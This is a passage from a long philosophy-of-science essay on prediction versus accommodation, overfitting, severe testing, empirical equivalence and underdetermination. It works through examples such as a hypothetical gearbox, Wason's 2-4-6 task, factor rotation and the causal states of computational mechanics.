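Jaynes was better placed when he imagined how someone had made Wolf's dice, because he knew a good deal about dice in general. *Gears vs Behavior* lists the specific patterns that his guess about an uneven last cut made likely. One pair of opposite faces (1 and 6, 2 and 5, or 3 and 4) should turn up at a clearly different rate from the other four faces. Because the pips are hollowed out, each low-numbered face should turn up slightly less often than the high-numbered face opposite it. Apart from those two effects, the rates should be equal.

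The rolls could have contradicted this. The rates of the six faces must add up to one, so five of them can vary freely. A model with one adjustable number for the uneven axis and another for the pips can match two of those five, which leaves three independent ways in which 20,000 rolls could fail to fit it. The white die's rolls did fit. The story of the last cut ruled out in advance a die with three clearly different axes, but it didn't predict which axis would be uneven, so Jaynes took that from the data.

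Wentworth analysed the same rolls by slightly different methods and reached the same result. He then used the model to predict that, when measured with calipers, the 3–4 axis should differ in length from the other two by much more than those two differ from each other, although the model doesn't fix by how much. This check could expose a rival explanation that also fits the rolls. If wear on the edges had disfavoured the same pair of faces, for example, the rolls might look the same even though all three axes measured equal.

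Jaynes's model was therefore imagined in a different sense from the three gears. Dice makers do sometimes cut dice unevenly, so the model had a reasonable prior probability, and he could name few other common faults that would make one pair of opposite faces differ from the other two. If he had imagined a grain of lead at a particular depth under a particular face, the same rolls would have supported his model much less.

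### Prediction and accommodation

Jaynes imagined the form of his model beforehand but took some of its numbers from Wolf's record. Philosophers say a model predicts a result if its maker didn't use that result to build it, and accommodates the result if the maker did. Many people feel that predictions deserve more credit. One good reason is that accommodation risks overfitting, in which a model with many adjustable numbers matches the accidents of one data set along with the pattern.

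There is an exact version of this for simple cases. Suppose someone takes $n$ readings of the wheel, each with a random error of variance $\sigma^2$. They then fit a formula by adjusting $k$ coefficients to make the squared error as small as possible. If the formula is a weighted sum of $k$ terms and has the right form, the average squared errors to expect are

$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right) \text{ on the old readings, and } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right) \text{ on new ones}$$

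taken at the same crank settings. With ten readings and five coefficients, the error on new readings is three times the error on the old ones. With ten coefficients, the formula passes through every old reading exactly, and that perfect fit reveals nothing about how it will do next time. But if someone made the formula up and adjusted nothing, $k$ is zero and the two errors are the same. This is a real advantage of an imagined model. Its score on the existing record is a fair guide to its score on new data of the same kind.

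John Worrall has developed the idea that a result's support for a theory depends on how the theory's maker used the result, regardless of when it arrived. On his account, someone who uses a result to fix an adjustable number in a theory can't also count that result in favour of the theory's general idea. Suppose someone believes the box contains a line of gears, measures the wheel turning at half the crank's speed, and sets the ratio of tooth counts to one half. The measurement supports that ratio, given that there are gears, but it doesn't support gears over belts, because a believer in belts could have chosen the pulleys to match. However, rigid gears keep the same ratio at every speed, whatever their tooth counts, whereas a belt may slip when the crank turns fast. If the ratio stays at one half at high speed, that result favours gears, even if someone had recorded it years earlier.

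Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, compare two hypothetical scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we know nothing else about their methods, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, but Annie's good fit isn't. If we can see that Annie guarded against overfitting, for instance by penalizing her theory for each adjustable parameter, Penny has no special advantage, and Annie may even do better because she had more data to work with.

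This helps address the case against giving novelty any special weight. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called it irrelevant whether someone proposed a hypothesis before or after examining the evidence. Bayes' rule seems to support him, since the likelihood doesn't depend on when anyone learned the result. The historian Stephen Brush found little sign that physicists of the 1920s gave more weight to the bending of starlight than to the long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit merely because Einstein had predicted the bending before it was observed. If Hitchcock and Sober are right, novelty is a sign that a model was built carefully, and people who can inspect how it was built don't need that sign.

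Avoiding overfitting makes a model's future outputs more accurate, but it doesn't show that the model's internal structure is right. Someone who imagines three gears and someone who imagines five can both avoid overfitting and still make the same predictions. In 1869 Albert Ladenburg proposed that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a triangular prism, rather than the ring Kekulé had proposed. Both shapes give one compound when one hydrogen atom is replaced and three when two are replaced. Chemists therefore couldn't use those counts to choose between the shapes, regardless of which was thought of first.

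### One winner out of many

In the formula above, $k$ counts the numbers that somebody openly adjusted. It does not count the choice among ready-made models, and an imaginative person can make many models to choose from.

Suppose 1,024 models each predict ten yes-or-no outcomes at random. Each model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the expected number of perfect scores is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. Someone shown only a model with a perfect score would see that it had never been wrong and that nobody had fitted it to data, but it has only an even chance of getting an eleventh outcome right. Picking that model once the outcomes are known uses the data just as much as building a single model with ten yes-or-no switches and setting each one to match the outcomes, because ten switches have 1,024 possible settings.

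How much this should trouble us depends on what we know. Suppose each model independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being infallible, and otherwise guesses. If we name one model in advance and it gets all ten predictions right, the probability that it is infallible rises to about 9 per cent. Learning later that 1,023 other models also entered doesn't change that figure, because their results have no bearing on this one. If we instead learn only that some model in the group had a perfect score, the probability that the group contains an infallible model rises only from just under 10 per cent to just under 15, because a perfect score was likely even if every model was guessing. Someone who privately discards failed ideas and publishes the survivor puts readers in the second position without their knowing it.

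Maher had earlier used coin tosses to argue that prediction deserves extra weight. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), he compares someone who correctly predicts 99 tosses in a row with someone who writes down the 99 results after seeing them. Both then predict that the next toss will land heads. We would trust the predictor, because no plausible crowd of guessers would produce such a record, so the predictor must have a reliable method. The record doesn't show that the predictor understands the method. If the predictor says that a dead aunt whispers the answers, the 99 successes are excellent evidence that the next answer will be right but rather poor evidence for that explanation.

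### When the owner chooses the tests

The owner of a model usually decides which predictions to check, so a wrong model can also build up an unbroken record through the choice of tests. Peter Wason studied this in an experiment he published in 1960. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind. They tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, along with their reasons for choosing them. Wason told them whether each set conformed, and asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

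The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many students first thought of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. One tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. Each set fit the rule, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. Only six of the 29 students gave the correct rule without first announcing a wrong one. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. A student who thought the rule was "add two" could have found the error at once by trying 1, 2, 9, which fits the actual rule but doesn't go up by two.

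Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students' strategy is usually a good one, although people often cite this experiment as proof of confirmation bias. The strategy, which they called positive testing, is to examine cases that fit the hypothesis. It failed here because the students' hypothesis was too narrow. Every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so no positive test could receive a "no". If the true rule had been "add two" and the guess "increasing order", only positive tests could have revealed the mistake.

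Suppose the hypothesis and the truth overlap, and each picks out the same fraction $h$ of all cases. If a fraction $d$ of all cases fit the hypothesis but not the truth, an equal fraction must fit the truth but not the hypothesis. A random positive test, on a case that fits the hypothesis, then exposes an error with probability $d/h$. A random negative test, on a case the hypothesis excludes, does so with probability $d/(1-h)$. If $h$ is 0.1 and $d$ is 0.05, the probabilities are 50 per cent and about 6 per cent. Positive tests are more likely to expose an error whenever the hypothesis picks out fewer than half of all cases, as most interesting hypotheses do. Someone looking for the cause of a rare disease, for example, would do better to start with people who were exposed to the suspected cause.

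Tweney and colleagues (1980) improved performance on Wason's task by telling people that there were two rules to discover, DAX and MED, and that every set of three numbers belonged to one or the other. DAX was Wason's rule and MED covered everything else. About 60 per cent got DAX right at the first attempt. A positive test of an idea about MED is also a negative test of an idea about DAX, so people carried out the informative tests without having to try to prove themselves wrong.

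The owner of the three-gear model is in a worse position than Wason's students. Their rule, "add two", was too narrow, but they could have discovered this by testing 1, 2, 9. "Three gears" may be too narrow in the same way, but no turn of the crank would reveal it, however hard the owner looks for a mistake.

People can keep a useful but wrong model of their home heating for a long time if they never need the one test that would expose it. A thermostat is a switch that turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the chosen temperature and off when the room reaches it. A typical furnace gives out heat at the same rate whatever the setting. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Michigan residents and found that some of them thought of the thermostat as a valve, like the knob on a gas cooker, so that turning it up makes the heat come out faster. He estimated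 that between a quarter and a half of Americans held this view.

The valve model predicts running costs well. A house loses heat at a rate roughly proportional to the difference between the temperatures inside and outside. If it is 0°C outdoors, keeping the rooms at 20°C takes about 25 per cent more heat than keeping them at 16°C. People who hold the valve model correctly expect a higher setting to use more fuel and a lower one at night to save some. Kempton noted that people who correctly understood the thermostat as a switch could get this wrong if they reasoned that reheating the house in the morning would cancel the night's saving.

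The valve model fails when someone comes home to a cold house, wants it at 20°C quickly, and turns the dial to 28. The house reaches 20 no sooner than it would have with the dial at 20, then keeps getting hotter until they turn the dial back. But it does warm up after they turn the dial, as they expected. To discover the mistake, they would have to set the dial to 20 on one cold evening and to 28 on another, and time how long the house took to reach 20. Hardly anybody has a reason to do that at home.

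### Severe tests

In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), the philosopher Deborah Mayo proposes a standard that covers all these cases. She argues that a hypothesis passes a severe test when the result fits it and would very probably have fit less well if the hypothesis were false. Her standard is stricter than Popper's condition for corroboration, because the test must have been likely to reveal an error if there was one.

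The set 8, 10, 12 was not a severe test of "add two", because it also fits many other rules. A warm house is not a severe test of the valve either. The best of 1,024 random guessers will have a perfect record about 63 per cent of the time, so the record isn't a severe test of the winner's insight. Turning the crank severely tests the claim that the number of gears is odd, but it can't show whether there are three or five. We therefore have to judge a test's severity separately for each part of a model.

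Mayo accepts old evidence for a claim, even evidence used to construct it, as long as the procedure would not have produced a false claim. In one of her examples, a teacher calculates the average of a class's test scores. The teacher's claim about the average is built from the same scores that support it, but it could hardly be wrong if the arithmetic is right. By the same standard, fitting ten coefficients to ten readings is a problem in a way that fitting a single ratio to many readings usually isn't.

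The probability of a worse fit if the hypothesis is false is hard to determine. "Not three gears" covers five gears, belts, and mechanisms nobody has imagined, and the same result has different probabilities under these alternatives. Mayo proposes testing in small steps, ruling out one specific error at a time. That works for an experimenter who can list the errors that matter, but someone who invented the whole mechanism may not be able to list them.

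### Frameworks known to be false

Some people use models that they believe to be wrong. *In praise of fake frameworks* recommends doing this deliberately, by assuming that an intuitive picture is false and reasoning with it anyway in a mental "sandbox", so that its conclusions don't spread to one's other beliefs. The essay's first example is the division of people into introverts and extroverts. Research on the "Big Five" dimensions of personality found that the traits people associate with each type do tend to go together. This would happen if there were two distinct kinds of people, but also if everyone lay somewhere on a single scale with most people near the middle, which seems closer to the truth. The author realised how easily the finding could be taken as support for two distinct kinds, and calling the picture "fake" made it easier to ask which part of it the research had supported.

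The other main example is from aikido, a Japanese martial art. The author's teachers spoke of extending *ki*, a kind of energy, through the limbs. The author didn't believe in *ki* but practised as though it existed, and learned to do things that took more than a decade to explain in terms of body mechanics. When a reader suggested that the later explanation was better, the author replied that talk of *ki* still works better for teaching. Choir teachers do something similar when they tell singers to imagine landing on a high note from above, which changes what the singer's throat does even though pitch has no literal height.

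*In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, an essay about the inner workings of AI systems, defends false models for a different reason. A specific mechanism yields checkable predictions, which may be accurate even if the mechanism is literally false. The alternative, "something stranger than that", is nearly always the better bet because it covers so many possibilities, but for the same reason it hardly predicts anything. The essay favours building several independent models and trusting a prediction more if they all make it. One commenter objected that this depends on the subject. Where the answer is sensitive to the details of the mechanism, as with questions about the far future, plausible models give very different predictions and many are badly wrong. As more models agree on a prediction, it becomes safer to rely on, but its success can reveal less about which of them is right.

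*Don't Believe Wrong Things* replies to the broader idea that a useful falsehood may be worth believing. It warns that people who deliberately believe something false damage the judgement they need to decide whether the belief is worth holding. A colleague of the author had convinced himself that the moon landing was a hoax. The author guesses that the colleague might once have given odds of a million to one against a hoax, would now give only a hundred to one, and had become easier to fool about other things. The essay accepts fake frameworks as long as they stay in a sandbox, where a person asks what a believer would conclude without becoming one.

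That seems a reasonable rule for *ki*. But the essay also makes the stronger claim that a model must be true to be useful. It can say this because it counts a model as true when what it predicts and what it rules out match what people observe. By that definition, the three-gear and five-gear models of the gearbox are both true if nobody opens it.

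## Different structures that give the same predictions

Models are empirically equivalent for a class of observations when they give the same predictions for everything in that class. The three-gear and five-gear models are equivalent for every turn of the crank, but anyone who opens the box can see which is right. Some pairs of models give the same predictions only for a narrower class of observations, while others would do so even if their internal parts could be observed. The importance of an equivalence therefore depends on the class of observations it covers.

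### How far the agreement goes

Two models may fit all the data collected so far but make different predictions about other data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. The total rules out six oranges, but the shopper may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the shopping bag would show which. Philosophers say that evidence like the total underdetermines the answer, meaning that it leaves open which of several incompatible hypotheses is true.

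Any finite set of readings leaves a similar gap. If a curve $f(x)$ passes through readings at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, then so does

$$f(x) + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

for every value of $c$, because the extra term is zero at all three points. A fourth reading, at $x = 4$, fixes $c$, since the extra term equals $6c$ there. But one can then add another term that is zero at all four points. Each new reading eliminates infinitely many curves and leaves infinitely many others.

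Models may also make the same predictions about every possible observation of a certain kind. A model with three gears and one with five make the same predictions about the crank and the wheel, so collecting more data of the same kind never helps distinguish them. An intervention sometimes does. For instance, when two quantities rise and fall together and either might cause the other, changing one can show which is the cause.

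The hardest cases are models that also agree about the results of interventions. For these, one has to specify which interventions are possible. Turning the crank is an intervention, and both boxes respond to it in the same way. They would respond differently only if someone reached inside and tried to jam a fourth gear.

### Newtonian worlds at different speeds

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) contains the best-known example of different structures that no observation could tell apart. Newton believed that the universe as a whole was at rest in absolute space, but he realised that his theory would make the same predictions if the whole universe were moving through that space at a constant velocity.

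His laws show why. The force between two bodies depends on where they are relative to each other, and it determines their accelerations. For bodies with masses $m_i$ and positions $x_i$,

$$m_i\,\frac{d^2x_i}{dt^2} = \sum_{j \neq i} F_{ij}(x_i - x_j).$$

Adding the same drift, $vt$, to every position leaves the differences $x_i - x_j$ unchanged, because the drift cancels, and the accelerations unchanged, because the second derivative of $vt$ is zero. Every motion that the laws allow is therefore still allowed with the drift added. Experimenters can't detect the drift by intervening, because they and their equipment drift too and can only apply forces that obey the same laws.

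There are infinitely many rival theories, one for each velocity, and Newton's physics permits no evidence that could decide between them. Van Fraassen holds that science aims only at theories that are right about everything observable, and these rivals don't threaten that aim. Critics object that a theory that has been right about observable things so far may be wrong about them tomorrow, so his caution should extend to its claims about them too. He replies, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that it isn't a principle of knowledge that "one might as well hang for a sheep as a lamb". In his view, people must take some risk to use a theory at all, but that is no reason to take more.

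The philosopher Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks this kind of example gives little reason to doubt science. A claim about absolute velocity is an extra addition to a theory which implies that nobody could have evidence for it. A Newtonian can drop the claim and keep the laws. Someone who believed in the wrong absolute velocity would still be right about gravity, masses and relative motions.

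### Rivals and rewordings

Some apparent rivals are one theory written in two ways. Quine imagined swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. The new book contradicts the old one sentence by sentence, yet anyone who knows about the swap can translate between them without loss. Two models are rewordings of each other if some one-to-one pairing of their parts preserves all the relations among those parts. The two gearboxes have no such pairing, because one has three gears and the other has five.

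Other cases are harder to classify. John Earman pointed out that Newtonian gravity can be described either as a force or as a curvature of spacetime, with the same resulting motions. Someone who thinks physics should say what gravity is will count these as two theories, while someone who cares only about how bodies move relative to one another may count them as one theory in two notations. The same question applies to the Newtonian worlds, which are rivals only if absolute velocity is real.

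In *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, John Worrall argues that theories which share every observational consequence must also agree on many clearly theoretical claims. On his own view, structural realism, two such theories can differ only about things no one could know. This wouldn't make the two gearboxes the same, because Worrall counts all observational consequences, including what someone would see after taking off the lid.

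### Two hidden causes and a rotation

In a standard statistical example, models agree on every observation even though they posit different causes. Suppose that pupils take tests in reading and arithmetic, and that two hidden causes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, produce their scores. The hidden causes are independent standard normals. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and knowing one is no help in guessing the other. With the scores measured from their averages, let

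$$\text{reading} = 5z_1, \qquad \text{arithmetic} = 3z_1 + 4z_2.$$

One can write this as $x = Az$, where $x$ is the pair of scores and $A$ is the table of weights. Because the causes are normal with mean zero, every probability about the scores follows from their covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each score and the extent to which the two vary together:

$$AA^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 15 \\ 15 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

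For example, a pupil who is 10 points above average in reading will on average be 6 points above average in arithmetic.

Now treat $z_1$ and $z_2$ as coordinates on a plane and rotate them through any angle. This gives two new causes, $w = Rz$, where the rotation matrix $R$ satisfies $R^{T}R = I$. The scores are then

$$x = Az = (AR^{T})(Rz) = A'w, \qquad A'A'^{T} = AR^{T}RA^{T} = AA^{T}.$$

The covariance is the same as before. The new causes are also independent standard normals, because a cloud of points drawn from two such normals looks the same from every angle. So no prediction about the scores changes.

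The causal story does change. After a rotation of about 53 degrees, the equations become

$$\text{reading} = 3w_1 - 4w_2, \qquad \text{arithmetic} = 5w_1.$$

In both versions, one cause affects both tests, but the other cause affects only arithmetic in the original version and only reading in the rotated one. A teacher who wanted to know whether there is a special talent for arithmetic would get opposite answers from the two versions. The number of causes can also differ, since one shared cause with a weight of $\sqrt{15}$, plus a separate cause for each test with a weight of $\sqrt{10}$, gives the same covariance.

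A feature of a model is identifiable when enough data of a stated kind would determine it uniquely. The scores of infinitely many pupils would identify the covariance but not the causes behind it. Different assumptions could make the causes identifiable. For example, if each cause took only the values 1 and −1, with equal probability, reading scores would be 5 or −5 in the original version and 7, 1, −1 or −7 in the rotated one. The two versions would still have the same covariance, but a few pupils' scores would be enough to tell which was wrong.

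An intervention could also show which structure is right. If someone held $z_2$ at zero, reading scores would vary as much as before and every arithmetic score would be exactly three-fifths of the reading score. Holding $w_2$ at zero would instead leave the variation in arithmetic scores unchanged and make every reading score exactly three-fifths of the arithmetic score. But to carry out either intervention, someone would have to know what the hidden cause was and how to control it.

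### What perfect prediction requires

Every perfect predictor of a sequence must make certain distinctions, even though the sequence's hidden causes remain undetermined. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved an early version of this in 1957. They considered machines that read symbols one at a time and use a rule to decide which strings to accept. These machines are deterministic, so the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state.

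A machine that accepts only the binary numbers divisible by 3 does not need to distinguish "1" (one) from "100" (four). Both leave a remainder of 1, and appending the same digits to each gives two numbers that also share a remainder. But it must distinguish "1" from "10" (two), because appending a 1 gives three, which is divisible by 3, and five, which is not. All strings therefore fall into three classes, one for each remainder. The smallest machine that does the job has exactly three states, and any other three-state machine that does it differs only in how its states are labelled.

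Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved a similar result for random sequences. Myhill and Nerode group pasts together if the same continuations are acceptable after them, whereas Shalizi and Crutchfield also take account of how probable each continuation is. Two pasts belong to the same "causal state" if

$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_1) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_2) \quad \text{for every possible future.}$$

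A simple example is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which two 1s never occur in a row. *The Elusive Present* (2015) describes a version in which 0 and 1 are equally likely after a 0, and a 0 always follows a 1. Only the most recent symbol affects the probabilities of what comes next, so there are two causal states, "after a 0" and "after a 1". Researchers call this the golden mean process because the number of allowed sequences (2 of length one, 3 of length two, 5 of length three) grows with each added symbol by a factor that approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618.

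A larger machine can predict the same sequence by remembering the last two symbols, as *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies* shows. It has three states, because the pair 11 never occurs:

| Last two symbols | Share of the time | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 0 |

The three-state machine forecasts exactly as well as the two-state one. It distinguishes 00 from 10, but every future has the same probability after 00 as after 10.

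Shalizi and Crutchfield begin their proof that the causal states are special by showing that a predictor does worse if it groups together pasts that have different futures. Its forecast is then a mix of several forecasts, and the mix is more uncertain than those forecasts are on average. For example, someone who ignores the last symbol of the golden mean process can only say that the chance of a 1 is one third, which leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty per symbol (a fair coin toss has one bit). Someone who remembers the last symbol faces a fair coin toss two-thirds of the time and no uncertainty otherwise, which averages about 0.67 bits. A predictor that does as well as possible therefore never groups such pasts together, so it can differ from the causal states only by splitting them into smaller groups.

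Splitting costs memory. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the memory that a set of states requires by

$$C = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the time spent in state $i$. This comes to about 0.92 bits for the two-state machine and 1.58 for the three-state one. They prove that no optimal predictor has a lower $C$ than the causal states, and that any optimal predictor with the same $C$ has the same states, except perhaps for pasts that have zero probability. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* accordingly describes every other optimal predictor as the causal states in disguise.

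*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) describes the "even process", in which 1s come only in blocks of even length. After an odd number of 1s, another 1 is certain, so a perfect predictor must in some way keep track of whether the current block is odd or even so far. No fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to show this, because the block may be longer than that number. The process therefore has two causal states, one for odd and one for even.

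In the terms of the forest fire example, if a model predicts perfectly, its states must map onto the causal states, but it may have more states than it needs to make those predictions.

### Limits of the result

The result requires the best possible prediction of futures of every length. A sequence that repeats 0, 0, 1 forever has three causal states, one for each position in the cycle. Predicting only the next symbol requires just two groups of pasts, those that end in 00 and those that don't.

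It also doesn't cover predictors that are very good but not optimal. Suppose the chance of a 1 is 0.50 after 00 but 0.51 after 10. There are now three causal states, yet a two-state predictor that ignores the difference loses less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per symbol. An observer would need tens of thousands of symbols to notice. Shalizi and Crutchfield avoid this problem by assuming that the exact probabilities are known. They also assume that the probabilities stay the same over time and that predictors use only the sequence's past.

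The uniqueness of the causal states also depends on choosing the smallest optimal predictor. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that, without that choice, one could make a machine's internal states more and more elaborate without changing the sequence it produces. If the real source of the golden mean sequence stored the last two symbols, the three-state machine, not the two-state one, would describe it correctly.

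Causal states describe the observed sequence, and different sources can produce the same sequence. One clerk could write the golden mean sequence by looking at the last symbol on the page, tossing a coin to choose the next symbol if it is 0 and writing 0 if it is 1. Another could copy a sequence that someone prepared in the same way years ago. Their pages would have the same statistics and the same two causal states. But if someone changed a 1 to a 0 as soon as it was written, the first clerk would toss a coin for the next symbol, while the copyist would still write 0 because the prepared sequence has a 0 after every 1.

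Shalizi and Crutchfield use the word "causal" in a deliberately weak sense. They start from Hume's idea that one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first, and they replace "always follows" with fixed probabilities. The states also depend on the direction of reading, even though a clerk writes the sequence in only one direction. Someone who reads the golden mean sequence backwards assigns the state at each point by the symbol that a forward reader would see next. After a 0, that symbol could be 0 or 1. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) notes that knowing the state in one direction can therefore leave the state in the other uncertain.

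According to *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (2017), machines that generate a sequence are less constrained than machines that predict it, because a generator can be in a state that can't be inferred from the past. One such generator, due to Löhr, has three states, yet under some settings it needs less memory, as measured by $C$, than the minimal predictor of the same sequence. (More states can mean less memory if the machine spends most of its time in one of them.) The machine that predicts a sequence with the least memory may therefore have a different structure from the one that generates it with the least memory.

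Finally, the causal states depend on what people choose to observe. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes them as best predicting the chosen observables while attributing as little structure as possible to the system. If someone listened to the gearbox as well as watching the wheel, the best predictor might need more states.

### Whether the ties last

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that philosophers had overstated the importance of empirical equivalence. According to the seminar slides *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020), they attacked the theses that every successful theory has empirically equivalent rivals and that no conceivable evidence could settle the choice of theory.

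They reply to the first thesis that equivalence holds only relative to the instruments and background assumptions of the time. For example, chemists couldn't tell by counting compounds whether benzene was Kekulé's ring or Ladenburg's prism, but in 1929 Kathleen Lonsdale used X-rays to show that the six carbon atoms of a closely related compound lie in a flat hexagon. Whether the Newtonian worlds are equivalent also depends on background assumptions. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels at a fixed speed through an ether at rest in absolute space. If so, experiments with light could in principle reveal absolute motion. Michelson and Morley looked for the effect in 1887 and didn't find it, and physicists eventually gave up the ether.

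Laudan and Leplin also deny that theories with the same observable consequences must be equally well supported. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they point out that a theory may follow from a more general theory that has its own evidence. Similarly, the mechanic's experience with other boxes from the same factory favours three gears over five.

Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, makes a related criticism of arguments that infer what is reasonable from what is logically possible. He accepts that any finite body of evidence follows from indefinitely many incompatible theories. This shows that nobody can deduce a theory from data, but not that all those theories deserve equal belief. He distinguishes the claim that every theory has at least one equally well-supported rival from the much stronger claim that every theory is as well supported as any of its rivals. In his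 view, Quine's remark that people may hold on to any belief "come what may" is a truism if it means only that they are psychologically able to. The remark is interesting if it means that holding on is always rational, but Laudan finds no good argument for that.

Quine's defenders can answer that rules of reasonable inference also belong to the web of belief, so people could revise them too. That makes the rules hard to justify from outside the web, but it doesn't give people who already accept them a reason to treat three gears and a miniature demon as equally likely. In the gearbox case, Laudan's distinction lets us dismiss the demon, but five gears remain a serious rival to three.

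One response to Laudan and Leplin is that it may not matter if two theories stop making the same predictions, as long as every theory has some rival that matches its predictions at any given time. André Kukla tried to show that such rivals always exist by giving recipes for constructing them. For any theory, one can propose that its observable consequences are true but the theory itself is false, or that the world obeys it only while someone is looking. Kyle Stanford replies that these rivals raise the same doubt as Descartes' evil demon, which applies to ordinary beliefs as much as to science. Philip Kitcher asks critics to produce a real rival before he considers whether it threatens his confidence.

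Stanford nevertheless thinks there is a serious problem that doesn't depend on exact equivalence. A rival theory may fit all the current evidence but make different predictions from the accepted theory about future evidence, and scientists may not have thought of it. He argues that this has happened repeatedly. When Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, for example, the available evidence also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet conceived. He infers that today's best theories probably have unconceived rivals too. He accepts that history gives only fallible evidence for this, and his critics dispute how far his argument applies to modern science. For the gearbox, the argument is a reason to lower the upper limit on the three-gear model's probability, to leave room for mechanisms that nobody has described.

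In *Down to Earth Underdetermination*, Belot challenges Kitcher's way of assigning the burden of proof. He starts with geophysicists, who try to work out what is inside the Earth from measurements at its surface. Any finite set of measurements fits a vast number of possible interiors, so geophysicists narrow the choice by appealing to simplicity and general plausibility. Belot then asks which methods would still leave the choice open if the data were complete.

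Whether complete data would reveal a planet's interior depends on the method. In gravimetry, researchers use the gravitational field at the surface to infer how mass is distributed below. Newton proved that a spherically symmetric body attracts objects outside it as if all its mass were at its centre. A uniform ball, a ball with a dense core and a hollow shell therefore have the same external field if their total mass is the same. Even complete data on the field would be compatible with infinitely many interiors. Complete data from beams of neutrinos would fit only one pattern of density, because denser matter absorbs more of a beam, but nobody had put this method into practice when Belot wrote. Complete data on how long earthquake waves take to cross the planet would uniquely identify some possible interiors but not others.

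Belot describes all such problems with a function $K$ that takes each possible state of a system to the complete data it would produce. The data determine the state only if $K$ is invertible, which means that no two states produce the same data. In the example of the school tests, $K$ takes the weights $A$ to the covariance $AA^{T}$ and isn't invertible, since every rotation of $A$ gives the same covariance. Belot then extends the idea to whole theories by imagining a function that takes every possible theory of the universe to everything people would observe if it were true. Mathematicians have no general theory of when such functions are invertible, but Belot knows of none who come close to claiming that most are. He concludes that it would be very incautious to assume, without argument, that our best theories have no equivalent rivals.

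That seems a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that the rivals exist. Belot concedes that a space of all possible theories may not strictly make sense. In his geophysical examples, researchers also have an accepted theory that supplies $K$, so the open question is about the Earth's interior, not the laws of physics. They can also combine methods, as Laudan and Leplin would expect. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis shows how strongly the planet resists changes to its rotation. This rules out a uniform ball, because it means that more of the mass lies near the centre than a uniform ball would allow. But many possible interiors fit both the wobble and the external field, and we may never be able to look inside a distant star.

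### Simplicity as evidence and as a rule of choice

When two models predict equally well, people usually choose the simpler one. Quine called this preference pragmatic, but he refused to contrast pragmatic reasons with evidence. Revising beliefs in line with such preferences, he wrote, "at bottom, is what evidence is". Shalizi and Crutchfield apply Occam's razor, the maxim that it is pointless to do with more what one can do with less, to the task of prediction. The two-state machine is clearly better for that task, but this doesn't show that the source of the sequence has two states.

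Simplicity sometimes affects the likelihoods. Suppose one workshop makes only gearboxes with a ratio of one half, and another makes ten ratios, including one half, equally often. Finding that a gearbox has a ratio of one half multiplies the odds in favour of the first workshop by ten, because its narrower range makes that result ten times as probable. This is ordinary evidence, which depends on the two hypotheses giving the result different probabilities. When two models give every result the same probability, simplicity can make a difference only through the prior.

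The prior then needs a justification. A factory that pays for every gear has a reason to use no more than it needs, so a mechanic can reasonably expect its boxes to be simple. A factory that often patches old designs may leave idle gears in its boxes, so the prior should favor the simpler model less. If the mechanic knows nothing about how the box was made, choosing three gears over five saves effort but gives no independent reason to think there are three.

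Structures that give the same predictions may also be equally simple by a given measure. Researchers who look for hidden causes behind test scores often choose a rotation in which each cause affects as few scores as possible. In the reading and arithmetic example, the original version and the version rotated by 53 degrees each have one weight equal to zero, so researchers can't use this rule to choose between a special talent for arithmetic and a special talent for reading.

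Making a model simpler can mean claiming less about the world or claiming more. Newtonians who drop absolute velocity claim less, and a weaker claim is at least as probable as the stronger one that implies it. Someone who says the source of the golden mean sequence has only two states claims more, because this rules out a source that remembers the last two symbols. Perfect forecasts support the weaker claim that the predictor treats a past ending in 0 differently from one ending in 1.

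## False theories that predicted new facts

The three-gear model only predicted more of the behavior people had already seen from the wheel. Some scientific theories correctly predict a kind of phenomenon that nobody involved had observed, or a precise number that nobody used to build the theory. Scientific realists take such success as strong evidence that a theory is at least roughly true, even in its claims about things nobody can see.

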